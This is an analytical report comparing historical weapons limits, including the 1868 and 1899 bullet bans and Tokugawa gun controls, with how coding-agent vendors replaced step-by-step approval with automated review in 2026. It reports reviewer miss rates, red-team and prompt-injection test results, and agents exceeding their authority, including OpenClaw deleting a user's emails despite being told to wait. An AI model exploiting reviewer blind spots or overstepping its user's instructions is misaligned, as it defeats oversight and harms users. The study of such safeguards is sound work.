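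Cost explains why the conversion was slow better than it explains why the decision came late. Vergun gives an estimate of $120 million for half a million carbines, or about $240 each, including labour and the heavier barrel. A programme of this kind takes years even without opposition. Technicians had to travel from base to base, and *Anniston Army Depot to modify Army M4 carbines* (Bacchus, 2014) describes a depot tracking more than a million parts.

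But the army was also buying new carbines, and from 1994 on it could have ordered them without the limiter. It kept ordering them with the limiter until 2010. Switching sooner would have left fewer carbines to convert, so cost was a reason to decide early. In April 2026 the army received the first XM8 carbines, which it plans to use in place of the M4A1 in close-combat units (*US Army accepts first delivery of XM8 Carbine*, 2026). Some of the units first in line for conversion may therefore keep their converted carbines for little more than a decade.

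## Limits set above the army: bullet treaties and Japan's control of guns

An army could drop the magazine cut-off or the burst limiter whenever it chose. In 1868 and 1899, governments instead agreed not to use two kinds of bullet. Both agreements set common limits and still have legal force, although states now read the older one very differently. The Tokugawa, the military rulers who governed Japan from 1603 to 1867, cut back gun-making across the country while no foreign army was near enough to take advantage.

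### The 400-gram line

In 1863 the Russian army developed a rifle bullet that exploded on hitting a hard surface, to blow up enemy ammunition wagons. A version from 1867 also exploded on hitting something soft, such as a person. In 1868 Tsar Alexander II called for an international rule against such bullets, and delegates from 16 states met in St Petersburg.

*Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) explains that their motives were mixed. An ordinary bullet already put a man out of action, so an exploding one only made his wound worse. But Russia also feared an expensive arms race. Britain, which had the smallest army of the great powers and relied on technology to compensate, resisted any wider limit on new weapons, and the delegates settled on one narrow ban.

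Russia wanted to keep using explosive bullets against wagons. The other delegates doubted that a soldier in battle would save them for the proper targets, and the conference banned them altogether. The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (International Committee of the Red Cross, treaty database) covers "any projectile of a weight below 400 grammes" that is explosive or carries an inflammable substance. The smallest artillery shell at the time weighed 400 grams (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012, *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)*, part of a Red Cross study of customary law). A rifle bullet weighed about 30 grams, so few weapons of the day fired projectiles between those weights.

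In the First World War, armies fired exploding bullets at aircraft. They later added light grenades and explosive rounds for use against vehicles and equipment. The 1868 rule, read literally, bans all of these, but Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck report that no state objected.

Lawyers have since narrowed the rule to fit what armies do. The British military manual that Trobec quotes allows explosive rounds for "defeating materiel targets" even if they happen to wound people, but not rounds designed solely for use against people. The version in the Red Cross study bans only the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode inside the body, and the United States has disputed even that. Some scholars think the ban now covers only bullets meant for a single enemy, which would let armies fire a grenade at a group.

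States have therefore ended up close to the partial ban that Russia first wanted. The 400-gram limit is still in the treaty, but states don't follow it. They have kept more closely to the core of the rule, the ban on bullets meant to explode in the body. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a comparison of past attempts to limit weapons, finds that armies have not commonly used such bullets. But a ban based on intent is harder to check than one based on weight, because a wound doesn't show whether the gunner was aiming at the man or at the truck behind him.

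### The dum-dum dispute

The Lee-Metford, the British rifle with the early magazine cut-off, fired a narrow bullet in a hard metal jacket. After an 1895 campaign in Chitral, on India's north-west frontier, British soldiers complained that the bullet did not stop a charging man. British arsenals responded with bullets that left the soft lead core exposed at the tip, so it expanded on impact. The best known came from Dum Dum, near Calcutta. Finabel (2026), the European army commanders' organisation that published Trobec's study, points out that the plain lead bullets of earlier decades had also expanded.

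The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the issue of expanding bullets at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, attributes the ban partly to public anger over the wounds these bullets had caused in Sudan the year before, and partly to national interest. Few armies besides Britain's used them, so other governments could support a ban without giving up much.

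Britain's delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that ordinary bullets didn't protect soldiers against the determined attackers they met in colonial wars, whom he called savages. He also objected that the main evidence came from a German professor who had fired a different bullet into animal carcasses. Captain William Crozier of the United States complained that nobody had shown the dum-dum to be needlessly cruel. The Americans wanted a general rule against excessive injury, because a manufacturer could design around a specific description. Other delegates replied that states would never agree on what was excessive. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban.

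The *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* commits its parties to abstain from using "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body". Like the 1868 treaty, it binds them only in wars among themselves, and it stops applying when a non-party joins either side. The ban therefore never applied to colonial wars, which weakens Ardagh's public argument. He wrote that he could have accepted the ban but for some doubt about whether Britain's standard bullet was acceptable even in "civilized warfare". Britain apparently wanted to keep expanding bullets for European wars too.

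Britain had not signed, but it went back to ordinary bullets for the South African War, which began that October. It joined the declaration in August 1907, after dropping its plans to use expanding bullets. Its military delegates still advised joining only if everyone else did, because they feared facing an enemy with more effective ammunition.

The United States never joined the Hague ban on expanding bullets. Its law of war manual, as Chas explains, treats an expanding bullet as unlawful only if it is "calculated to cause superfluous injury", and a Defense Department review reaffirmed this position in 2013. According to Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, states apply such general principles mainly through internal legal reviews of new weapons. American reviewers can therefore approve a hollow-point bullet, which expands because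 of a cavity in its tip, if they find that the extra injury serves a military purpose, whereas the Hague wording would require them to reject it. American forces have used expanding bullets for hostage rescue and counterterrorism but not as standard ammunition.

Police forces widely use expanding bullets because they stop a person faster and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. The American manual cites this police use as evidence that states don't consider the bullets inherently inhumane.

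The declaration has 59 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets, 1899*, a Swedish copy of the treaty record. States have often accused each other of breaking it, but Coupland and Loye knew of no proven violation when they wrote *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets* (2003).

### Why the bullet bans lasted

The same conference also banned gas shells and projectiles dropped from balloons, and neither ban held in the First World War. The table compares these limits with some later ones, using the case histories in Scharre and Lamberth.

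| Limit | Value to armies at the time | What the rule covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Modest | The whole type | Largely held |
| Gas, First World War | Unknown, possibly decisive | Shells but not canisters | Collapsed within nine months |
| Gas, Second World War | Small against troops with masks | All gas | Held between powers that could retaliate |
| Bombing of towns, 1907 | High and rising | Undefended towns only | Failed |
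| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | High | Attacks without warning or rescue | Failed |

The best-supported explanation for the success of the bullet bans is that expanding bullets gave armies little advantage. An ordinary bullet usually disables a soldier, and it goes through cover better than an expanding one. In 1899 a Dutch delegate said that his country's troops were happy with jacketed bullets in colonial fighting for that reason. The history of gas also supports this explanation. Germany hoped in 1915 that gas would break the stalemate on the Western Front, but by 1939 commanders knew that it would add horror without deciding battles, and they mostly left it unused. However, expanding bullets must have had some advantage, because Britain defended them and police buy them. Historians also judge a weapon's value after they know whether armies gave it up, which makes this explanation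 look stronger than it is.

Wounds were unreliable evidence that an army had used expanding bullets. Surgeons in South Africa learned to associate these bullets with shattered bone and large cavities, but any fast bullet can sometimes produce a wound like that. Wounds could therefore reveal widespread use but also lead to false accusations. A captured cartridge is much better evidence, because anyone can see whether the jacket covers the tip. The many unproven accusations could have led armies to retaliate with expanding bullets of their own. They generally didn't, which suggests that they saw little to gain from abandoning the ban.

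Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on fear of retaliation. They argue that armies in battle hold back because the enemy might do the same, and that international disapproval counts for little. British use of the dum-dum bullet fits this. Britain fired it at people on the Indian frontier and in Sudan who could not reply in kind, but did not use it against the Boers, who had modern rifles. Police and hostage rescuers don't face retaliation in kind either. But these are also the situations in which stopping one attacker instantly matters most, so usefulness explains the pattern equally well. British newspapers had also turned against the bullet by the time Britain fought the Boers.

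Gas gives clearer evidence that the threat of retaliation can restrain the use of a weapon. In the Second World War, Germany never used gas on the battlefield against powers that could respond in kind, while Japan used it against China, which had none. The threat works because each side's restraint protects the other side's soldiers. An AI agent vendor that drops its approval prompt in response to a rival doing so can only win back sales, as in the two-vendor game.

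A clear line also seems to help, but it is neither sufficient nor always necessary. Rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others broke down once commanders found them impractical. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship gave up its only real protection. The 400-gram limit was clear, yet states ignored it once they wanted light explosive shells. The vaguer aim behind it survived. Germany fired gas shells in 1914 and early 1915, before it exploited the loophole for gas released from canisters. The ICRC warns of recent reversals in the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, although those treaties forbid the weapons outright.

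Legal obligation explains little about why armies avoided expanding bullets. By its own terms, the 1899 declaration stopped binding the countries fighting the First World War in 1917 at the latest, when the United States joined, but armies did not then switch to expanding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status has almost no bearing on whether it succeeds.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

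Guns reached Japan in the mid-1500s and spread quickly. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them in the invasion of Korea in 1592. Tokugawa Ieyasu took control of the country in 1603, after a long period of civil war. In *Giving Up the Gun*, the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then returned to the sword for some 250 years. Scharre and Lamberth accept his account and describe how the government did it:

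1. In 1607 it ordered all gunsmiths to move to the city of Nagahama and made every order subject to its approval. It approved almost none but its own.
2. In 1609 it put the gunsmiths on a salary, which they received whether or not they made any guns.
3. It kept a few orders going at very high prices. Some gunsmiths still found so little work that they turned to making swords.

Output fell to 250 to 300 small guns every second year, with a few dozen large ones in the alternate years. At that rate, a century of production would have yielded at most 15,000 small guns for about half a million samurai, or one for every 33 men. The salaries also gave the people with the most to lose from the policy a reason to accept it.

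Perrin mentions the prestige of the sword and suspicion of foreign inventions, but he treats the lack of an enemy as decisive. Japan's neighbours were weak, the sea protected it, and after a rebellion in 1637 it faced no serious threat at home. In England, by contrast, war loosened the limits on guns. In 1523 Henry VIII barred anyone with an income below £100 a year from owning a gun, but twenty years later, at war with France, he allowed guns to every male aged 16 or over.

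Scholars disagree about whether Japan gave up guns. Even in Perrin's account, the government never outlawed them. The historian David Howell argues that they remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to keep wild animals off their crops. On this view, the Tokugawa restricted guns as weapons of war but tolerated them as farm tools. Figures for official orders would leave out guns already in circulation and any that smiths made without permission.

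Peace alone might also explain much of the decline, since an army that fights no battles has little reason to buy guns. The case is therefore weak evidence that a government can suppress a technology people badly want, but better evidence that a limit can last for centuries when no competitor tests it.

The policy was a common limit within Japan, because no regional lord could openly order guns without approval, but it was unilateral towards the rest of the world. When Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports, his guns fired 64-pound shot. Japan's coastal cannon were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds. The Tokugawa government, or shogunate, fell in 1867, and its successor rapidly built a modern army. A national law limiting AI agents would likewise be common at home but unilateral abroad if foreign vendors could still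 sell agents without the limit.

### What comparisons of arms control find

Watts reviews weapons from poison to blinding lasers and identifies six traits that affect whether states will accept limits on them: effectiveness, novelty, how widely armies have deployed them, whether military medicine can treat the wounds, how much they upset the balance of power, and notoriety. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made a similar list for outright bans. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Watts and Crootof both consider effectiveness the most important factor.

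Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states want each limit and whether it can work. Whether states want it depends on how useful and how horrible they think the weapon is. Whether it can work depends on how clear the line is, whether states can comply and check that others do, and how many states must take part. These studies compare a few dozen cases that differ in many ways at once, so they can't measure how much each factor matters.

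The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how countries can check compliance without inspectors. It capped the total tonnage of the largest warships in five navies, with Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty did not provide for inspections, presumably because a shipyard can't easily hide a battleship. Limits of this kind lasted 14 years, until Japan, which resented its smaller share, let them expire.

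Most weapons are easier to hide, and inspections can expose military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare mainly because a state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that it becomes easier to attack. The negotiations over a 1971 treaty against nuclear weapons on the seabed ran into this problem. The Soviet Union wanted every installation there open to inspection, but the United States refused because inspectors would also have seen its non-nuclear equipment. Bullets largely avoid this problem because a cartridge reveals very little about an army's plans.

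Limits on military AI are very hard to verify. Scharre and Lamberth note that a guided bomb with advanced software can look the same as one without it, and that a state could update the software as soon as inspectors left. They suggest limiting things that outsiders can see, such as a weapon's size, its behaviour or the computer chips it needs. For example, states worried about swarms of intelligent drones could ban all small armed drones. But a broader ban requires states to give up more weapons that they find useful, so they are less likely to accept it.

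Limits on commercial agents differ in the same way. A vendor reveals nothing new when a rival inspects its approval prompt. But to prove how strict its automated review is, the vendor might have to disclose what the reviewing model blocks and misses, which would also help anyone trying to get a harmful action past it.

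## Usage data: how step-by-step approval gave way in coding agents

The approval prompt in coding agents has a fuller record than most limits on commercial agents, because vendors' announcements, documentation and release notes show when most changes to it were made.

Claude Code initially asked users to approve every file edit and shell command (a line of text that tells the computer to run a program) by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A job with 50 such steps needed 50 answers, and the agent waited for each.

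Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, interrupts its users less because by default it works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can edit the project's files and run commands but can't reach the network. It asks for approval only when it needs to go outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of its use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would have needed a person's approval.

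### Users loosened the limit first

Vendors also let users turn off the approval prompts. Docker's *YOLO Mode* lists a setting for this in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Many users turned the prompts off while prompting was still the default.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy counts a session as fully auto-approved if Claude Code ran without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 before the study came out. Such heavy users may have wanted the agent to work more independently from the start, so the rise could partly reflect who they were rather than a change in their habits.

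Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, who had about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks experienced users have shifted from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but they may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, with more occasions to interrupt.

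In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons had little to do with danger. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

Users who kept the approval prompts rarely refused. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, put the approval rate at 93%, and by August the company's figure was 97%. Fading attention could explain the rise, but so could newer models that proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic's August announcement reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work. This is a better sign of inattention to individual prompts, because users evidently still used their judgement when asked about the whole job, although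 rejecting a plan often just means asking for a better one.

According to the same announcement, by June 2026 almost half of active users of the command-line version (49.5%) had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. About 62% of users had at some point turned off all the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. That 25% isn't comparable with the 20% and 40% from February, because it counts only the setting at the start of a session.

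Nearly all of these figures come from a vendor with a product to promote, and outsiders can't check them. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* is a partial exception because its data don't come from an AI laboratory. It reports little human supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns, which is consistent with Anthropic's account.

### The vendors' timeline

The main changes to the products' defaults and options came between late 2025 and October 2026:

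- In late 2025, Cursor's version 2.0 began running commands in a sandbox and asking for approval only when the agent needed to leave it, as Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains.
- On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced automated review in Claude Code under the name "auto mode". It was an optional preview on the Team plan, and an administrator had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*.
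- On 23 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar option for Codex called Auto-review.
- By 3 June, Cursor had its own Auto-review, as *Cursor Adds Auto-Review Run Mode* (2026) reported. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, wrote in the week of the launch that it was already the default for new users. Cursor's documentation described it as the default mode by 23 June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026).
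- In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) let customers who reach Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud opt in to auto mode. On 10 July it made the mode available to all Claude Code users.
- On 7 August, a new Codex release gave users a quicker way to hand approvals to automated review, as *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes. Users still had to choose it.
- On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, as Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed that day.
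- By 28 September, it was the default in new versions of Claude Code generally, according to Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*.
- In the last week of October, Anthropic was due to make it the default for individual and team plans in most other Claude apps.

Large customers moved later. In August Anthropic left auto mode optional on its enterprise plan, its API and the three clouds to give administrators time to review it, and planned to change those defaults within about a month. On 10 September, Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* (2026) tested version 2.1.248 through Amazon's cloud and found auto mode available only with newer models. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, versions before 2.1.283 still started in the old manual mode on Amazon's cloud.

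Large customers therefore kept the prompt as their default for up to six weeks longer than individuals did. Their administrators can also set a different default or turn auto mode off, and in October Anthropic promised to email them before changing the default for their organisations. A few companies switched sooner than they had to, including Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

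Individuals got less warning, and not all of them welcomed the change. Vonk (2026) had chosen auto mode himself in June, but points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also affects people who have never thought about the question. On Cursor's forum, *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation* complains that version 2.5 removed a setting that made the agent ask before running commands that could discard work. *Run mode not respected* objects that a box ticked by default replaced the stricter mode the user had chosen. Forum complaints can't show how many users felt this way, but they show that some people valued the prompts and lost them without meaning to.

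Vendors tightened some limits while they loosened step-by-step approval. In late August, Codex's sandbox began blocking any request for access that it couldn't resolve, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). OpenAI also stresses in its documentation that automated review changes who answers a request without widening what the agent may access. In June, Claude Code added a prompt before the agent writes certain files that can run code.

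New prompts could be short-lived, however. On 3 November, Claude Code began asking before a web or shell action sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, according to its release notes, Anthropic (2026) replaced the prompt with an automatic refusal of a much narrower kind of command, so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop for it. The same release raised from 10 to 20 the number of messages that one desktop session could send to a user's other sessions before waiting for the user to type again.

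### How automated review works

In Claude Code, automated review takes the following steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later.
2. Most other actions go to a second model before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision.
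3. A fast check answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks again and reasons about what the user authorised.
4. If the model still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, the user has to decide.

The second check reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast check alone blocked 8.5%, while the two together blocked 0.4%. On 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

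The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee had caught and refused some of those 52. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

Five months later Anthropic made it the default. The reviewer had improved in the meantime. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking it, and after Anthropic's fixes its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The standard of comparison had also changed, because Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggested that the typical user was much less careful than the human reviewer the company had in mind in March.

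Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live customer database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This is the best field evidence that automated review does better, but it has a large gap because Anthropic didn't report how often it flagged each kind of session. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so if Anthropic flagged manual sessions less often, their overall rate of harm could be the same or lower. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

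The other two vendors published less about what their reviewers miss.

| Product | Ordinary or reviewed actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 0.4% of ordinary actions | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Codex, April 2026 | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 10% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped |
| Cursor, June 2026 | About 4% of reviewed actions | No figure given |

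Codex's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it received, while Claude Code's human users approved 97%, so a high approval rate needn't mean inattention. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests, and the agent found a safer way to continue after four of those denials. Only three of the 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review than with manual approval.

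Cursor's reviewer also rarely interrupts users, with about 7% of chats under automated review leading to at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak contrast this with some enterprise customers, for whom Cursor had previously blocked roughly 40% of actions. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because one figure counts chats and the other counts actions, and only some customers had the higher rate.

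### Where people still supervise agents

Coding tools sold to individuals are only part of the market. For its February study, Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions) made by agents that customers had built on its public interface. It found that 80% of the calls came from agents with some safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible.

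The 80% isn't the share of actions that anyone approved, and the 73% is an upper bound. A Claude model classified each action from its context, and researchers who checked its work found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Counting actions also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. The model could also have missed human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it.

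People supervised agents less on harder tasks. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, before automated review arrived, so it is a baseline for later comparisons and can't show whether these limits have lasted.

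Some restraint comes from the model itself. Anthropic trains its models to stop and ask for clarification, and Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, the most common reason, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. This limit doesn't depend on an approval setting, but a vendor could train it away in a later model without changing the interface.

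Claude Code also kept some prompts for drastic actions. By default it won't automatically approve the deletion of critical folders, even in the mode that skips other checks. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar principle, that everyday actions should run without friction and riskier ones should stop for review. Such prompts are only a small disadvantage to a vendor because they seldom appear, and people may be more likely to read them because they are rare.

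### OpenClaw

A vendor can at least choose its own agent's default behavior. OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can change its code, and no company can make every OpenClaw user keep an approval prompt.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to check her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway and carried on after she told it to stop. She wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

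SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), which quotes Yue's posts, explains that the set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

Her limit was only a sentence in the conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it. An approval prompt built into the program would have blocked each deletion until she answered, even if the model had lost her instruction. One incident can't show how often OpenClaw ignores instructions, but other agents have the same problem. SmarterArticles also describes an October 2026 benchmark by Zhiping Zhang and colleagues, in which agents built on four leading models exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. Agents that completed more tasks were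 no better at staying within their authority. The tests used situations chosen to make overstepping likely, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

There is little sign that OpenClaw pushed the vendors to adopt automated review. Anthropic launched auto mode a month after Yue's accident, but neither its launch post nor OpenAI's mentions OpenClaw. Both companies present automated review as a safer alternative to the setting in their own products that turns the checks off, and that setting may have been the unrestricted competitor that mattered most.

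### Four explanations

Rivalry between vendors is consistent with part of the timeline. Three vendors introduced automated review within about ten weeks, and Cursor appears to have imitated OpenAI. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* uses OpenAI's name for the feature and almost the same pitch, that the agent can work longer with fewer approvals and "safer execution". Cursor then changed its default, and Anthropic followed about ten weeks later. The two-vendor game predicts this kind of quick response to a close rival.

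Rivalry explains less well why automated review began. Anthropic introduced it before either Codex or Cursor had it. OpenAI tested its own reviewer on staff sessions from March 2026, so the two companies may well have been working on the idea at the same time. Codex's sandbox already interrupted users less than Claude Code did, which could have put pressure on Anthropic, but Anthropic's announcements don't give that as a reason.

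Anthropic also competed on how well its safeguards worked. Its August announcement includes an outside test of whether hidden instructions could hijack agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Codex's Auto-review. Even without automated review, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the gap mostly reflects the models rather than their reviewers. Still, a vendor that advertises such results has some reason to keep its reviewer strict.

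Vendors also gain when agents run longer. The 25% higher code output among business customers who adopted auto mode suggests this, though it is only a correlation. Anthropic argued that the mode makes it more practical to leave its newest models running for hours on large tasks. It also stopped charging individual and team users for the reviewer's computing costs, presumably because it expected to benefit in some other way. The hope of more usage helps explain why vendors wanted the change but not its timing, since they had the same incentive throughout 2025 and Anthropic moved its large customers last.

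User fatigue has stronger support as an explanation, because users were abandoning approval prompts before any of the three vendors replaced them. Users also faced many prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were turning off the checks entirely.

Impatience and fatigue are hard to separate because they would produce much the same data. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests they still cared about what the agent did. But the habit of reviewing plans may be weakening too. Vonk stopped using plans in June, and Aleinikov declared the separate planning mode dead.

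Users were already tired of approval prompts in 2025, so the arrival of a workable replacement explains better than fatigue why the defaults changed in 2026. Anthropic built its reviewer on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, both recent models at the time. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted, so a reviewer built on an earlier model would probably have missed more risks or interrupted more often.

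The evidence that the replacement for step-by-step approval was ready is much better for Claude Code than for Cursor. Before changing the default, Anthropic offered auto mode as an option for almost five months, had outsiders attack it and published its miss rates. Cursor made its reviewer the default for new users within days of launch. It had tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled actions from staff sessions and on invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions got through.

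Whether the change loosened or tightened the limit also depends on the user. People who had read every prompt carefully lost a check that worked for them, unless they switched back. For people who had turned off all prompts, automated review was a new limit. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code also suspends any of their standing rules that would let almost any command through.

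## Market records: limits on volume and speed

Limits on volume and speed are easier to measure than approval prompts, because somebody usually has to publish a number.

### How vendors cap usage

Software sends requests to an AI model through an API, an interface between programs. The vendor measures this traffic in tokens, which are short fragments of text. Anthropic's *Rate limits* caps the monthly bill for each customer tier and the traffic per minute for each model. The traffic figures below, from December 2026, are for Claude Opus 5.5.

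| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 2 million | 400,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10 million | 2 million |

New customers may start with lower limits, while the largest customers negotiate their own and have no monthly cap. Limits at the top have loosened. Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits* reports that in December 2025 a customer on Tier 4 of the older scheme could spend up to $5,000 a month.

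The allowance under the per-minute limits refills at a steady rate. Each request uses some of it, and once it runs out, the API rejects requests until enough has been restored. A separate "ramp limit" caps usage per minute at the customer's highest recent level plus a fixed step, so Anthropic may reject a sudden burst of requests even from a customer far below the normal limit.

These limits still let agents act too fast for people to supervise. At 1,000 output tokens per request, a customer on the lowest tier can make 400 requests a minute, or more than six a second. The $500 cap would stop that customer long before the end of the month, but an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. Token limits also restrict computing rather than consequences, since a command that deletes a database takes very few tokens.

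Anthropic says the limits are meant to reduce misuse and manage capacity. They are fairly weak against deliberate misuse because a user can spread requests over many accounts, which Ansari lists as one way to attack such controls.

Limits that customers set for themselves are closer to a throttle. A company can cap its own monthly spending below Anthropic's maximum, or cap one team's traffic to leave capacity for the others. Because the company both pays for a runaway agent and controls the setting, a rival's looser limits give it little reason to raise its own. This corresponds to the case in the two-vendor game where a limit saves its adopter at least as much as it costs.

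### Computing supply or competition

Subscribers to coding agents pay a fixed monthly price, so the vendor loses money on the heaviest users unless it caps their usage. Claude Code and Codex have both had five-hour and weekly quotas. Woolf (2026), in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets*, explains that the five-hour quota spreads out demand so that servers don't overload. The weekly quota stops subscribers from using a month's allowance in a day and then cancelling.

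Anthropic has changed Claude Code's caps in both directions.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | Added a weekly limit to the existing five-hour limit |
| Late March 2026 | Reduced individual subscribers' limits at peak hours |
| 6 May 2026 | Doubled the five-hour limit and ended the peak-hour reduction |
| 13 May 2026 | Raised the weekly limit by 50% for a limited time |
| 14 September 2026 | Set the weekly limit at 25% above its original level |

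When Anthropic announced the weekly limit, it blamed a small number of subscribers who ran the agent around the clock, and others who shared or resold their accounts. The later changes mostly followed the supply of computing power. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* credits the May increases to new data-centre capacity. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the purpose of the SpaceX deal was to raise subscribers' limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* describes the earlier caps as rationing to avoid overwhelming the servers. The peak-hour reduction is hard to explain except by limited computing power, since an agent's mistakes are no more dangerous at busy times.

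The September change points in the same direction. Anthropic said from the start, in *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), that the 50% increase was temporary, but it kept extending it. When it announced the August extension, it said that it hoped to make the increase permanent but warned that capacity might be tight (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*). Eleven days later it announced a permanent rise of 25%, which it acknowledged was a 17% reduction from the level then in force (quoted in Reece, 2026). If the original limit was 100, subscribers had been getting 150 and would now get 125. In *The Raise That Is a Cut*, paddo (2026) argues that a promotion lasting four months had in effect become the product.

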